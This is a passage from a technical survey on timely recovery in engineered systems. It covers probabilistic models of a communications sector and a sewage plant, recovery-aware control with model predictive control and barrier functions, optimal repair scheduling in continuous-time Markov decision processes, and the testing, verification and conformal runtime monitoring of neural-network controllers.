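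How quickly the sector recovers varies widely across the 166,375 states without service. Calder and Sevegnani plotted the probability of recovery against the deadline for 11 representative states. If every channel at every site is under maintenance, the probability of recovery is below 0.8 within 10 hours and above 0.9 within 40 hours. Recovery is slowest when all three sites have suffered a major failure, such as a flood. Even then, the probability of recovery within 48 hours is at least 0.9, so they conclude that the sector is survivable for α = 48 and p = 0.9.

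This result depends on the repair rates and not on how the sector lost service, so the doubtful figure of 10^(−10) doesn't affect it. Calder and Sevegnani assume that the repair rates are the same after a disaster as on an ordinary day. In the code they print, a site also recovers from a major failure at the same rate as engineers clear a minor problem with its surroundings. Yet in their cost figures, which are fictional but keep the real proportions, repairing a major failure costs 30 times as much as clearing a minor problem, so it would be surprising if the two took equally long.

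The probability of recovery also depends on the number of repair crews. In the model, repairs at the three sites proceed independently, and the sector regains service as soon as one of them finishes. With exponential repair times, a mean of 62.5 hours per site gives a 0.9 probability of recovery within 48 hours. With only one crew, repairing one site at a time, the probability would drop to 0.54.

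*Evaluating Repair Strategies for a Water-Treatment Facility using Arcade* (Haverkort, Kuntz and colleagues, 2010) uses PRISM to compare repair strategies for a simplified water-treatment plant by cost, reliability, availability and survivability. Adding crews and using non-preemptive priority scheduling worked best. Under this scheduling, a crew finishes its current job before moving to the most important one waiting. A designer could add repair crews to the model of the communications service in the same way and calculate its survivability under each strategy.

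In the recovery curves, sectors whose sites have a minor problem with their surroundings recover faster than sectors with the same failed channels but no such problem. Calder and Sevegnani don't explain this, and they calculated that the same minor problem makes losing service more likely. There is no obvious reason why a power-line fault would speed up the repair of a transmitter, so the faster recovery may be an artefact of the model.

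The survivability formula also has no durability bound. Service returns as soon as one site is partly working, even if the other two are still down. From such a state, the probability of losing service again within 48 hours is between 0.00025 and 0.30, depending on what is wrong at each site. A sector could therefore meet the 48-hour requirement and soon lose service again.

Recovery after three major failures is the slowest, but it may be among the most durable, because the first site to return has all its channels working and a low risk of losing service again. After a series of channel faults, the first repair may restore only one transmitter, so the next fault could disable the site. To distinguish these cases, an operator can replace "¬noservice" inside F with P≥q(G[0,β] ¬noservice), as in the nested formula for the database.

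### A sewage plant in heavy rain

A storm drain is hard to model as a CTMC, because the time until it overflows depends on how much water is already in it. Ghasemieh, Remke and Haverkort used a hybrid Petri net to find out when the sewage system in the Dutch city of Enschede would overflow, in *Analysis of a sewage treatment facility using hybrid Petri nets*. A hybrid Petri net has ordinary places with tokens, which can represent whether a pump is working, and continuous places, which represent tanks. Pumps move water between the tanks at rates that stay fixed until a tank fills or empties or a token moves.

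Earlier methods for nets that combine fluids and random events could solve the equations only for one or two tanks. The method used for Enschede allows any number of tanks but only one random event, which can happen only once. Ghasemieh and colleagues used this event for the repair of a pump, so they had to fix the time of the failure in advance and repeat the analysis for different failure times. Fixing the failure time makes this a GOOD model.

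Once the repair time is known, everything else in the model is predictable. A program can therefore divide the possible repair times into ranges within which the plant behaves the same way, then add up the probabilities of the ranges that lead to a good outcome. The repair time can have any distribution, so a modeller doesn't need the exponential phases that a CTMC requires.

The early algorithms computed the probability that the plant was in a given condition at a given moment. Engineers also needed a time-bounded "until" operator to require that the streets stay dry until the repair. *Survivability evaluation of fluid critical infrastructures using hybrid Petri nets* introduced a logic with this operator, called Stochastic Time Logic, and applied it to a plant that treats and distributes water. *Fluid Survival Tool* describes a program that checks formulas in this logic. Both papers abbreviate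 the logic's name to STL, but it is not signal temporal logic.

Avritzer and colleagues give the Enschede requirement for a failure of the pump that carries sewage into the plant. If the pump fails at hour s, the formula is

(street dry) U[s,s+30] (pump repaired),

where "street dry" means that almost no water has overflowed. The repair takes two hours on average and has an exponential distribution. The probability that it takes more than 30 hours is about 3 in 10 million, so the 30-hour deadline hardly matters. What matters is whether the repair finishes before the sewers overflow.

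Avritzer and colleagues varied the flow of water into the sewers from 6 to 13 units per hour and the time of the pump failure from half an hour to five hours after the start. The probability of meeting the requirement fell as the flow increased, and it was lower for late failures, especially when the flow was high. The sewers can store 20 units, and the plant can process 5.25 units per hour in the long run. Every flow tested was higher than that, so the sewers were already filling before the pump failed, and a later failure left less room.

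We can reproduce this pattern by treating the sewers as one tank. Avritzer and colleagues describe the tank as full at the start, but a full tank would overflow at once in heavy rain, so assume that it is empty. If r is the flow into the tank, the time from the failure to the overflow is

(20 − (r − 5.25)s)/r

hours. For r = 8 and s = 1, this is 2.16 hours, and a repair finishes within that time with probability 1 − e^(−2.16/2), or 0.66.

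| Flow per hour | Pump fails at hour 1 | Pump fails at hour 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 8 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| 12 | 0.42 | 0 |

The last entry is 0 because the tank overflows just before hour 3, while the pump is still working. As with the database, the results depend on the shape of the repair-time distribution. If every repair took exactly two hours, both entries in the first row and the 0.66 in the second row would be 1, and the other three entries would be 0.

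Because s is fixed, none of these probabilities is the chance of surviving a storm in which the pump might fail at any time. To get that chance, an engineer would have to average the results over the possible failure times, weighting each by its estimated likelihood. If heavy rain makes the pump more likely to fail, failures during heavy rain should get more weight. Analyzing two failures in the same storm would require a method that allows more than one random event.

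The formula also doesn't require the street to stay dry after the repair. Suppose the flow is 8 units per hour, the pump fails at hour 1, and the crew repairs it at hour 3. The tank then holds 18.75 units and gains another 2.75 per hour, because the flow is still more than the plant can process. It overflows 27 minutes after the repair, yet this history satisfies the formula. It would be better for residents if the formula also required the street to stay dry for a period β after the repair, with β at least as long as the rain is likely to last.

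## Computing controls that recover quickly and stay safe

The studies in the previous section predict how well a system recovers under repair rules its designers have already chosen. A controller must choose what to do, such as how far to turn the wheel, which robot to recharge, or whether to try a quick but risky repair. If equations predict the effect of each input, a program can search for a good plan or rule out inputs that would make recovery late. It can also look for the choices that make a timely recovery most likely when repair times are random.

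### Searching for the best pairs

Chen and colleagues' controller, ResilienC, searches for plans with the best recoverability-durability pairs. It needs a linear model, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the inputs. The limits on the inputs, such as a maximum steering angle, must also be linear.

The pair depends on when φ is true, so the program gives each step a variable z that is 1 if φ holds there and 0 if it doesn't. Linear inequalities tie z to the state. For the condition y ≤ 0.8 and a very large number K, they are

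(z − 1)K ≤ 0.8 − y ≤ zK.

Setting z to 1 forces y to be at most 0.8, and setting it to 0 forces y to be at least 0.8. Two counters then run backwards from the end of the plan, where both are 0. The recovery counter is 0 wherever φ is true and otherwise one more than its value at the next step. The duration counter grows by one for each step of an unbroken good stretch, and during a violation it keeps the length of the good stretch that follows. Chen and colleagues give this example:

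| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Recovery counter | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Duration counter | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The score depends only on the values at step 0. With α = 3 and β = 5, this plan scores (3 − 1, 2 − 5) = (2, −3), and the longer good stretch from step 6 adds nothing to the score.

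The result is a mixed-integer linear program, which has linear constraints and requires some unknowns to be whole numbers. Standard solvers can find its exact optimum, although the solving time may grow exponentially with the number of 0-or-1 variables. These solvers maximise one quantity at a time, so ResilienC solves a series of problems. It first finds the plan with the longest duration, then the longest duration among plans that recover at least one step sooner, and so on until no plan qualifies. It then discards every pair that ranks below another in the sign-based ordering.

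The procedure as printed doesn't handle the case where the car can't get back within the planning period. Its first bound excludes plans that never restore φ before the last step, so in that case the list of plans is empty and the controller needs some default action.

After each search, a selection rule picks one plan from the list. The controller carries out only the first step of that plan and then searches again from the new state. Engineers call this scheme model predictive control.

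### Two studies in which no plan passes

In the lane-keeping study, the car travels at 10 metres per second and starts outside a lane that extends one metre either side of its centre line. The deadline α is 1.8 seconds, β is 2.5 seconds, and each plan covers six seconds in steps of 0.1. In the delivery study, two robots must visit two regions by set deadlines and keep their batteries at 10 units or more, with α = 25 steps and β = 20. One robot starts with only 5 units, so φ is false at first. These are the complete lists of optimal plans from the starting positions:

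| Study | φ returns after | φ then lasts | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 2.0 s | 4.0 s | (−0.2, 1.5) |
| | 1.7 s | 0.3 s | (0.1, −2.2) |
| | 1.6 s | 0.2 s | (0.2, −2.3) |
| Delivery | 29 steps | 24 steps | (−4, 4) |
| | 28 steps | 21 steps | (−3, 1) |
| | 16 steps | 15 steps | (9, −5) |

Every pair contains a negative number, so every plan ResilienC can choose from in either list misses at least one bound. If the search is exact, no plan meets both bounds, because any that did would be on the list or have been replaced by another that also met both. The lists also show that slightly looser deadlines would be enough. A lane-keeping deadline of 2 seconds or a delivery deadline of 28 steps would let one plan pass.

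Chen and colleagues tried four selection rules. One takes the fastest return, one takes the longest duration, and one takes the pair closest to the best conceivable values. The adaptive rule favours whichever margin is harder to achieve at that moment. In simulation, the rules produced these pairs:

| Rule | Lane keeping (seconds) | Delivery (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest return | (0.3, −2.2) | (9, −5) |
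| Longest duration | (−0.2, 1.5) | (−4, 4) |
| Closest to ideal | (−0.2, 1.5) | (−4, 4) |
| Adaptive | (0, −2) | (2, −1) |

Under the first rule, the car returned to its lane after 1.5 seconds but left it again 0.3 seconds later. Under the second rule, it returned 0.2 seconds after the deadline and then stayed there. The first delivery robot can also restore φ early by charging quickly, but if the second robot skips charging to save time, its battery soon drops below 10.

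Two of the simulated results don't fit the lists. The car's return after 1.5 seconds is faster than any plan the search found, and the delivery pair (2, −1) ties with all three planned pairs, so a complete list should contain it. Either the simulations allowed something the planner ruled out or the lists are incomplete. In the lane study, the cause may be the limit on how far the steering can change between steps, if each new search doesn't account for the steering angle just used. In the delivery study, the requirement depends on what happens up to 60 steps after the moment at which it applies, but the plan ends at step 60, so at step 29 a window that should cover steps 59 to 89 shrinks to two steps.

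Each new search also restarts the deadline, because it measures α from the present instead of from the start of the violation. The plan that returns after 2 seconds is 0.2 seconds late at first. Three steps later, the same return is 1.7 seconds away, so it scores as 0.1 seconds early. A designer can correct this by reducing α before each search by the time already spent in violation.

A lane-keeping decision took 78 milliseconds on average, which fits within the 100-millisecond time step, though some decisions may have taken longer. A delivery decision took 11.5 seconds. That may be acceptable for a plan made before departure, but if the model's time step of 0.1 is in seconds, the decision took 115 times as long as a step, which is too slow for control during the trip.

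### When time-robust control gives the same answer

An older approach maximises time robustness alone. Chen and colleagues prove that any plan optimal in this sense also has an optimal pair, which would make time-robust control a special case of theirs. This holds only if φ is already true at the start, because the time-robust problem requires a positive score there. The recovery time is then 0, and the best plan keeps φ true for as long as possible. For a car already outside its lane, the time-robust problem has no solution.

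The proof assumes that time robustness equals the time for which φ stays true. This is correct when φ is a single predicate, but it can fail for other formulas because the paper's definition scores each predicate separately. Suppose φ is "in zone 1 or in zone 2", and a drifting cart can stay in zone 1 for at most six readings. It can then cross into zone 2 or leave both zones. Both plans have a time robustness of 5, because the score for "or" is the higher of the two zones' scores at the start. Only the plan that crosses into zone 2 keeps φ true after the sixth reading, so the plan that leaves both zones is time-robust but does not have an optimal pair.

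### Forcing a return with a barrier function

Searching through whole plans is slow, and some controllers avoid it by restricting the input at each instant. They use a barrier function h, a number computed from the state that is at least 0 exactly when φ holds. For a car following another, h could be the gap in metres minus 1.8 times the speed. The usual restriction is

dh/dt ≥ −h.

Inside the safe set, this condition lets h fall towards 0 but not below it. Outside the set, it forces h to rise, but the required rate shrinks as h approaches 0. If h starts at −1, the condition guarantees only that h stays at or above −e^(−t). That bound never reaches 0, so the condition can't guarantee a return to the safe set by any deadline.

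Requiring h to rise at least as fast as c√|h| while it is negative solves this. The value of √|h| then falls at a rate of at least c/2, so the system returns within 2√|h₀|/c, where h₀ is the starting value. For h₀ = −4 and c = 1, the limit is 4 time units. Dorsey, Garg and Goel (2026), in *Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters*, extend this idea to a system with an unknown constant in its equations. Their controller estimates the constant, maintains an upper bound on the estimation error, and requires a faster rise to allow for that error. The bound on the recovery time doesn't depend on the unknown constant, but the effort needed to meet it does, so the guarantee holds only while the actuators can supply that effort. In their simulations, a controller that used a fixed, wrong value for the constant did not keep the system in the safe set.

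In a second approach, the designer picks the deadline directly. Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti (2026), in *Constricting Tubes for Prescribed-Time Safe Control*, put a lower bound on h that starts at h₀ and rises to 0 at the deadline. If the bound rises at a constant rate, that rate must not exceed σ, the fastest rate at which the actuators can always raise h, so the shortest deadline is |h₀|/σ.

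In Gadginmath and colleagues' cruise-control example, a car travels at 24 metres per second, 30 metres behind another doing 20. Here h₀ = 30 − 1.8 × 24 = −13.2 and σ is 0.70 per second, so the shortest deadline is 18.79 seconds. This "minimum recovery time" is much longer than the car needs, as we can calculate from the same figures that full braking restores the headway in about 3 seconds. Even the hardest permitted braking raises h slowly at first, because the gap is still closing, but h rises faster as the car slows. A floor that also rose slowly at first and then faster would allow a far shorter deadline. Gadginmath and colleagues acknowledge that a floor fixed in advance is conservative. They also don't guarantee that choosing an acceptable input now will leave one available later.

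In *Exact-Time Safety Recovery using Time-Varying Control Barrier Functions with Optimal Barrier Tracking*, Chen, Cassandras and colleagues (2026) make h follow a chosen path that reaches 0 exactly at the deadline. In another car-following example, with a 15-second deadline, this took about 25% less control effort than a finite-time barrier and 65% less than a fixed-time one, both of which returned early. They count an early return as needless effort, but it raises the pair score, and returning exactly at the deadline leaves no room for delay.

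They also simulated a roundabout where cars sometimes enter a new section too close to a conflicting vehicle. In balanced traffic, the exact-time method averaged 0.161 time steps of emergency braking per car, compared with 0.232 for the finite-time barrier and 0.536 for a controller with no recovery method. In heavy traffic, the exact-time and finite-time methods both averaged 0.375.

All three methods are meant to keep the system safe indefinitely after the deadline, which is a stronger requirement than safety for any finite duration β. They differ in what can happen before the deadline. Under the finite-time rule, h cannot fall below 0 again once it has recovered, so the first return lasts and the resilience atom is true. Because φ is h ≥ 0, the return also has a first instant, which the atom requires in continuous time. With a rising floor, the system can return early and leave again as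 long as h stays above the floor, so this method guarantees only stabilisation. Exact tracking satisfies the atom because h stays negative until the deadline.

In many vehicles the input changes the acceleration, so a position limit must be differentiated twice before the input appears. In *Prescribed Time Higher Order Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions*, Janani, Tayal and Kolathaya (2025) derive conditions for recovery by a chosen time in such systems and test them on a unicycle model and an inverted pendulum.

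### Repeated visits with deadlines

Some robots must restore a condition many times on a schedule. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback Completion Certificates for Repeated Dwell Tasks with Time Windows*, consider an inspection robot that must hold still at a station for several readings, starting within a given window. For a window [a, b] and a hold of β readings, the specification is F[a,b] G[0,β) φ, the stabilisation pattern with a release time. The robot may have to make several such visits, and one visit can count for every window that contains its start.

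For each station, the controller only needs to store the number of unserved windows and the length of the current hold. It first drops any window that contains another, so the rest have the same order by opening time and by closing time. As long as the robot has missed no deadline, the windows it has served are the earliest ones, so the count determines which windows remain. If a visit served a later window while an earlier one remained unserved, the visit began after the later window opened, so the earlier one had opened too. Since the visit didn't count for the earlier window, that window must already have closed, which means the robot had missed a deadline. For two stations, each with two windows and a two-reading hold, the controller needs at most 82 memory states, including one for failure.

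Disturbances can give one action several outcomes. Sun and colleagues divide the possible positions into regions and list, for each action, every region in which the robot might end up. A program then works backwards from the end of the mission, certifying an action if every listed outcome either completes the mission or leaves the robot another certified action. The robot can choose its next action after it sees the outcome.

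In a simulated patrol, a small quadrotor had to visit two stations twice each in wind. Each controller flew 12 paired runs:

| Controller | All windows met | Certificate kept, of 8 certified starts |
|---|---|---|
| Certified actions | 12 of 12 | 8 |
| Safe actions only | 12 of 12 | 3 |
| Certified for no disturbance | 12 of 12 | 3 |
| Full plan for no disturbance | 8 of 12 | 0 |

The first three controllers all ranked actions by a cost that included unfinished inspections, and all three met every window, so the experiment doesn't show that certified actions prevented a missed visit. However, the other controllers often reached states from which the model could no longer guarantee the remaining deadlines. The guarantee also raised the cost, which was higher for the certified controller than for the full plan on the eight runs where both finished.

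For a single station, the program computed a complete policy in about 18 milliseconds, after spending 623 milliseconds building and verifying the list of outcomes. The method requires all the windows to be known before the mission starts, which limits its use for unplanned recovery, where the window opens when a gust pushes the robot away. A designer could compute a new certificate at that moment, with α as the window's length, but Sun and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover tasks that arrive during the mission.

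### When the best repair depends on the time left

In a Markov model, a controller can choose actions that change the probability of returning in time, but it can't plan an exact return time. A continuous-time Markov decision process (CTMDP) is a CTMC in which a controller, or "scheduler", chooses among actions with different jump rates. The time-bounded reachability problem is to find the highest probability any scheduler can achieve of reaching a goal state within time α.

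Suppose a system has failed and must recover within 2 time units. Action A is a careful repair that succeeds at rate 1 and never does damage. Action B is a hasty repair that succeeds at rate 3 but destroys the system at rate 1. A alone succeeds in time with probability 1 − e^(−2), or 0.865. B alone succeeds in time with probability (3/4)(1 − e^(−8)), or 0.750. A scheduler that starts with A and switches to B near the deadline is more likely to succeed than either action alone.

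Let V be the highest probability of success with time t left. Over a short extra period d, A succeeds with probability d and otherwise leaves the chance at V, so the total is V + d(1 − V). B succeeds with probability 3d and destroys the system with probability d, so the total is V + d(3 − 4V). The better action gives

V′ = max(1 − V, 3 − 4V), with V = 0 when no time is left.

B is better when 3 − 4V exceeds 1 − V, that is, when V is below 2/3. With little time left, V is small, so B is better and V = (3/4)(1 − e^(−4t)), where t is the time left. V reaches 2/3 at t = (ln 9)/4, or about 0.549. With more time left, A is better and V = 1 − (1/3)e^(−(t − 0.549)).

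| Time left | A alone | B alone | Best choice at each moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.221 | 0.474 | 0.474 |
| 0.549 | 0.423 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 0.632 | 0.736 | 0.788 |
| 2 | 0.865 | 0.750 | 0.922 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.750 | 0.989 |

With 2 units left, the best scheduler therefore uses A until 0.549 remains and then switches to B.

The switch risks destroying the system, which the requirement does not take into account. The system is still broken at the switch with probability 0.234, and B then destroys it before the deadline with probability 0.222. The scheduler thus raises the chance of a timely recovery from 0.865 to 0.922 but destroys the system 5.2% of the time. With A alone, every late system would still recover eventually. If an operator values a late recovery at a fraction w of a timely one, V starts at w instead of 0, and the hasty repair is never worthwhile once w is at least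 2/3.

A durability bound also changes when the controller should switch. Suppose a careful repair lasts for β with probability 0.9 and a hasty one with probability 0.6. The equation becomes V′ = max(0.9 − V, 1.8 − 4V), and B is better only when V is below 0.3. The best switching time is now 0.275 before the deadline, exactly half the earlier figure. Switching then gives a timely and lasting recovery with probability 0.793, compared with 0.783 at the old switching time.

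### Algorithms with error bounds

The example needs a scheduler that can change its action while the system waits in a state, which *Optimal Continuous Time Markov Decisions* (Butkova, Hatefi and colleagues, 2015) calls a late scheduler. An early scheduler must commit to an action on entering the state. Here the system stays in one failed state until the repair ends, so an early scheduler would have to pick A for the whole period and would achieve only 0.865. The higher figure therefore applies only if the repair crew can change its method midway.

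Neither kind needs a record of the whole past. *Finite Optimal Control for Time-Bounded Reachability in CTMDPs and Continuous-Time Markov Games* (2010) proves that schedulers using only the current state and the time do as well as any others. The program still has to find the switching times, and larger models rarely have a formula for them.

Butkova and colleagues' algorithm, Unif+, builds on uniformisation, which puts all states on one randomly ringing clock. It computes two probabilities:

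- The lower bound comes from the best scheduler that can count the rings so far but can't see the time. A real scheduler can do at least as well.
- The upper bound comes from an impossible scheduler that has advance information on how many rings will occur before the deadline. No real scheduler can do better.

If the bounds are too far apart, the program doubles the ringing rate and repeats the calculation. With faster ringing, the number of rings measures elapsed time more accurately, and knowing the total in advance helps less. For the repair example with 2 time units left, a rate of 4 gives bounds of 0.892 and 0.955, and a rate of 8 gives 0.903 and 0.931. The true value, 0.922, lies between the bounds in both cases. The program also gives the operator a scheduler that achieves the lower bound and can be used as a policy.

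Earlier algorithms divide the time to the deadline into small steps and approximate V on each step with exponentials or polynomials, or adapt the step size. Butkova and colleagues compared five algorithms on seven families of models, in about 2,350 configurations. Unif+ was usually the fastest for early schedulers. For late schedulers, it did well at low precision, but none of the three best algorithms was always the fastest. One family models the Google file system just after a disaster, when no server stores any data. The task is to compute the probability that every piece of data has at least one copy again by the deadline. On this family, an algorithm with an adaptive step size was the fastest for late schedulers in 23 cases, and Unif+ was the fastest in 11.

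Large models still take a lot of computation because all of these algorithms update every state many times. *Continuous-Time Markov Decisions based on Partial Exploration* (2018) addresses the same optimisation problem by exploring only part of the model. For an operator with a repair budget as well as a deadline, *Maximal Cost-Bounded Reachability Probability on Continuous-Time Markov Decision Processes* (2013) approximates the best probability of recovering within several cost limits at once, with a bound on the error. The method's running time is polynomial in model size but exponential in the number of costs, and it does not construct a scheduler that comes close to the best probability.

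## Testing and verifying recovery under learned controllers

The guarantees in the previous section come from equations that the controller uses. A neural network instead turns readings into commands through learned weights, none of which represents a deadline. Engineers therefore have to study the trained network and the machine together. They can search for a late recovery or try to prove that none exists. During operation, they can also predict whether the current recovery will finish in time.

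### A levitating magnet

ARCH-COMP is a yearly contest for tools that test and verify control systems. In one of its problems, a neural network has to keep a levitating magnet close to a reference position. Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, give the requirement, which we can write as

G[1,37]( |Pos − Ref| > 0.005 + 0.03|Ref| → F[0,2] G[0,1] (|Pos − Ref| < 0.005 + 0.03|Ref|) ).

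Whenever the position error exceeds the tolerance, the magnet must start a period of at least one second within tolerance no more than two seconds later. This is the stabilisation pattern with α = 2 and β = 1, applied only where φ is false. It suits a magnet that overshoots the tolerance band before settling, which would violate the resilience atom.

The testing tool chooses the reference, which can range from 1 to 3. A jump in the reference can make φ false before the magnet has moved. In the freer of the contest's two input formats, jumps must be at least three seconds apart. This is exactly α + β, so a magnet that returns at the deadline can still stay within tolerance for the required one second before the next jump. In the stricter format, the reference has three constant segments, so a test input is three numbers. Each simulation lasts 40 seconds, which is just long enough to reach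 a verdict.

### Searching for a late recovery

A falsifier is a program that searches for violations. It simulates the system with some input, computes the formula's robustness score, and uses the result to choose the next input. Suppose the reference is 2, so the tolerance is 0.065. If the largest error in the best one-second stretch that begins before the deadline is 0.050, the score is 0.065 − 0.050 = 0.015. A larger jump in the reference might lower the score to 0.005, and a still larger one to −0.005. The negative score means the falsifier has found a violation, which anyone can reproduce by running the same input.

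Khandait and colleagues gave each tool ten trials, with at most 1,500 simulations per trial. The table uses the three-number format to show how many trials found a violation. The second column uses a wider tolerance of 0.04 instead of 0.03.

| Search method | Original tolerance | Wider tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Random inputs | 10 | 4 |
| ARIsTEO | 10 | 1 |
| ForeSee | 10 | 5 |
| GLLMPro | 10 | 10 |
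| Ψ-TaLiRo | 10 | 0 |

The network violates its requirement. With the original tolerance, random testing took 277 simulations on average to find a violation, so roughly one input in 277 causes one. With the wider tolerance, random testing found a violation in four of ten batches of 1,500 simulations. This suggests a rate of about one input in 2,900, although ten batches give only a rough estimate.

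With the wider tolerance, Ψ-TaLiRo found no late recovery in ten searches, while GLLMPro found one in every trial, after 170 simulations on average. GLLMPro gives GPT-5, a large language model, the formula, the input format and the scores of earlier attempts, and prompts it for new inputs to try. The prompts keep the benchmark's original signal names, so GPT-5 may have recognised a published problem, although it still had to search for inputs that caused a late recovery.

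Even when its search finds no violation, Part-X can estimate the share of possible inputs that violate the requirement, by modeling how the score varies across them. In one problem with five cars, the requirement is that from any moment, the last two cars must begin, within 30 seconds, a five-second stretch in which they stay at least 8 units apart. Part-X found no violation, and its upper 95% limit on the violating share was zero to the printed precision. Yet CRLFal, which trains a learning agent to cause violations, found them in eight of ten trials.

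Another of the contest's problems is a steam condenser controlled by a recurrent neural network. The condenser's pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 from second 30 to second 35. None of the tools that tried found a violation, and Part-X estimated the violating share at no more than 0.0027%. The controller may well be correct, but the car example shows that violations can exist even when the estimate is very small.

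### Proving recovery with reachable sets

Verification tools follow all the possible trajectories at once. They start with a set of initial states and repeat two calculations for each control step:

1. Find a set that contains every command the network could give for the current states.
2. Use the machine's equations to find a set that contains every state it could reach before the next command.

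If the whole set lies inside φ from time α to time α + β, every trajectory has recovered by the deadline and stays recovered for β. This proves G[α,α+β] φ, which implies stabilisation. It doesn't prove the resilience atom, because a trajectory could enter φ and leave again before α. This is hard to rule out from the sets alone, because they don't show which states belong to the same trajectory.

The computed sets are usually larger than the true ones, and the excess can grow at each step. Suppose a controller sets u = −2x and the state changes to x + 0.1u. Every step then multiplies x by 0.8, so an initial range of ±0.1 shrinks. A crude tool might record only that x lies within ±0.1 and u within ±0.2, and forget that u always opposes x. It would compute a new range of ±0.12, and the range would grow by 20% at each step:

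| Steps | True range | Computed range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.08 | ±0.12 |
| 10 | ±0.011 | ±0.62 |
| 20 | ±0.001 | ±3.83 |

Current tools use more elaborate shapes and polynomials to preserve much of the relationship between state and command. They can also split the initial set into pieces and verify each separately, which reduces the error but multiplies the computation.

A long deadline gives the excess more steps to accumulate, and a long durability bound then requires the enlarged set to stay inside φ throughout a further period. Verification can stop before the end of β if the system's equations don't change with time, the set at one control step fits inside the set from an earlier step, and everything in between lies inside φ. Under these conditions, the system stays in φ forever. This works only if the computed set stops growing.

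Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compare four tools on 12 problems with neural controllers. Three of the problems resemble recovery:

| System | State variables | Requirement | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | Angle in range from 0.5 to 1 s | 0.6 s (CROWN-Reach), 4.1 s (CORA, JuliaReach) |
| Quadrotor | 12 | Height settles within a 5 s horizon | 33 s (CORA), 3,466 s (CROWN-Reach) |
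| Pole on a cart | 4 | Upright and centred from 8 to 10 s | 227 s (CORA, smaller initial set) |

The pendulum starts at or beyond the edge of its permitted range, has half a second to return, and must stay there for another half second, which takes only 20 control steps. The pole on a cart has fewer state variables than the quadrotor, but its controller has a latency of 0.02 seconds, which implies about 500 steps. The cart's position and the pole's angle start anywhere within ±0.1 and must end within ±0.001, so even a small overestimate of the reachable states would make the proof fail. CORA succeeded only after shrinking the initial range of each variable to 40% of its original width, which leaves 2.6% of the original volume.

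For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach split the initial set into 1,024 pieces, and JuliaReach could complete a proof only for an initial set 100 times narrower in each of six variables. The tools can also fail on systems that appear to behave well. In a spacecraft-docking problem with a 40-second safety requirement, CORA's simulations looked stable, but its computed set "explodes over time" and the result was inconclusive.

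These are small networks, with at most five hidden layers and a thousand neurons. The returning tools settled essentially the same instances in 2026 as in 2025, although JuliaReach became much faster on several. Training may help as much as better tools do. For a robot that must avoid an obstacle and be at its goal after six seconds, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a conventionally trained network, but only 2.3 seconds to verify one trained with whole sets of states instead of single points.

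### Predicting whether this recovery will be in time

A monitor can predict the outcome of the current trajectory without analysing the network. Suppose a car has just left its lane, and a program forecasts the next eight seconds from its recent movement. Even if the forecast satisfies F[0,3] G[0,5] φ, the engineer needs to know how far to trust it. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with conformal prediction, which uses a predictor's past errors to bound its next one.

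The engineer first collects k calibration drives that played no part in training the predictor. For each drive, the engineer subtracts the actual robustness score from the predicted one, then sorts these k differences from smallest to largest. For a permitted error rate δ, the bound C is the difference in position

p = ⌈(k + 1)(1 − δ)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 199 drives and δ = 0.05, p is 190. Suppose the 190th difference is 0.12 metres. With probability at least 0.95, the actual score of a new drive is then no lower than the predicted score minus 0.12. A predicted score of 0.20 gives a lower bound of 0.08, so the monitor can report a timely and lasting recovery. A predicted score of 0.10 gives −0.02, which is inconclusive.

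This works for any predictor, because a poor one only produces a larger C. It requires the calibration drives and the new drive to be independent draws from the same distribution. It also requires at least 19 calibration drives for a δ of 0.05, and at least 999 for a δ of 0.001.

The 95% is an average over all drives, so the bound can fail more often during recovery. If 4% of drives have strong gusts, the bound could be wrong on every one of them and still meet the guarantee. Calibrating on drives in which the car left its lane would be better. More than 5% of the monitor's positive reports can also be wrong. If the monitor reports success on only one drive in ten, up to half of those reports could be wrong.

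The scores here are in metres. *Conformal Quantitative Predictive Monitoring of STL Requirements for Stochastic Processes* (2022) left scores in units of time for future work, but the sorting rule works for any numerical score, so an engineer could apply it to the two margins of the recoverability-durability pair. Allowing each margin an error rate of 0.025 keeps the chance that either bound fails below 0.05. With 199 drives, both bounds would come from the 195th position in the sorted scores instead of the 190th.

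Most vehicles also have to estimate their position from camera images. In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) train a network to estimate the scores of a fixed list of simple formulas from images. A single calibration then covers every formula built from these with "and" and "or". A second version estimates only the present values and builds up the history itself. Its bounds were tighter over short periods, but the first version's were up to four times tighter over long ones. Both versions met their guarantee on driving data from the robotaxi company Waymo.

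These monitors use only past data, so they can evaluate a recovery only afterwards. With α = 3 and β = 5, the requirement becomes "φ was true eight seconds ago, or at some moment in the last three seconds it had been true for five seconds". The language that Hoxha and colleagues use can express this, but it has no "until", so it can't express the resilience atom. Their experiments used formulas with a single temporal operator, and a designer would have to add the nested recovery formula to the list before training.

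### When deployment differs from calibration

Engineers often calibrate in a simulator, but real vehicles behave differently. In *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023) preserve the guarantee by assuming a limit ε on the difference. One measure they allow is total variation distance. If it is 0.1, the probability of any event differs by at most ten percentage points between calibration and deployment.

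For this measure, their correction amounts to replacing 1 − δ with 1 − δ + ε in the rule for p. With 2,000 calibration runs and δ = 0.2, the bound is normally the 1,601st smallest error. With ε = 0.1, it becomes the 1,801st. Once ε reaches the permitted error rate δ, p exceeds the number of calibration runs (2,001 against 2,000 in this example), so there is no finite bound, however many runs are used.

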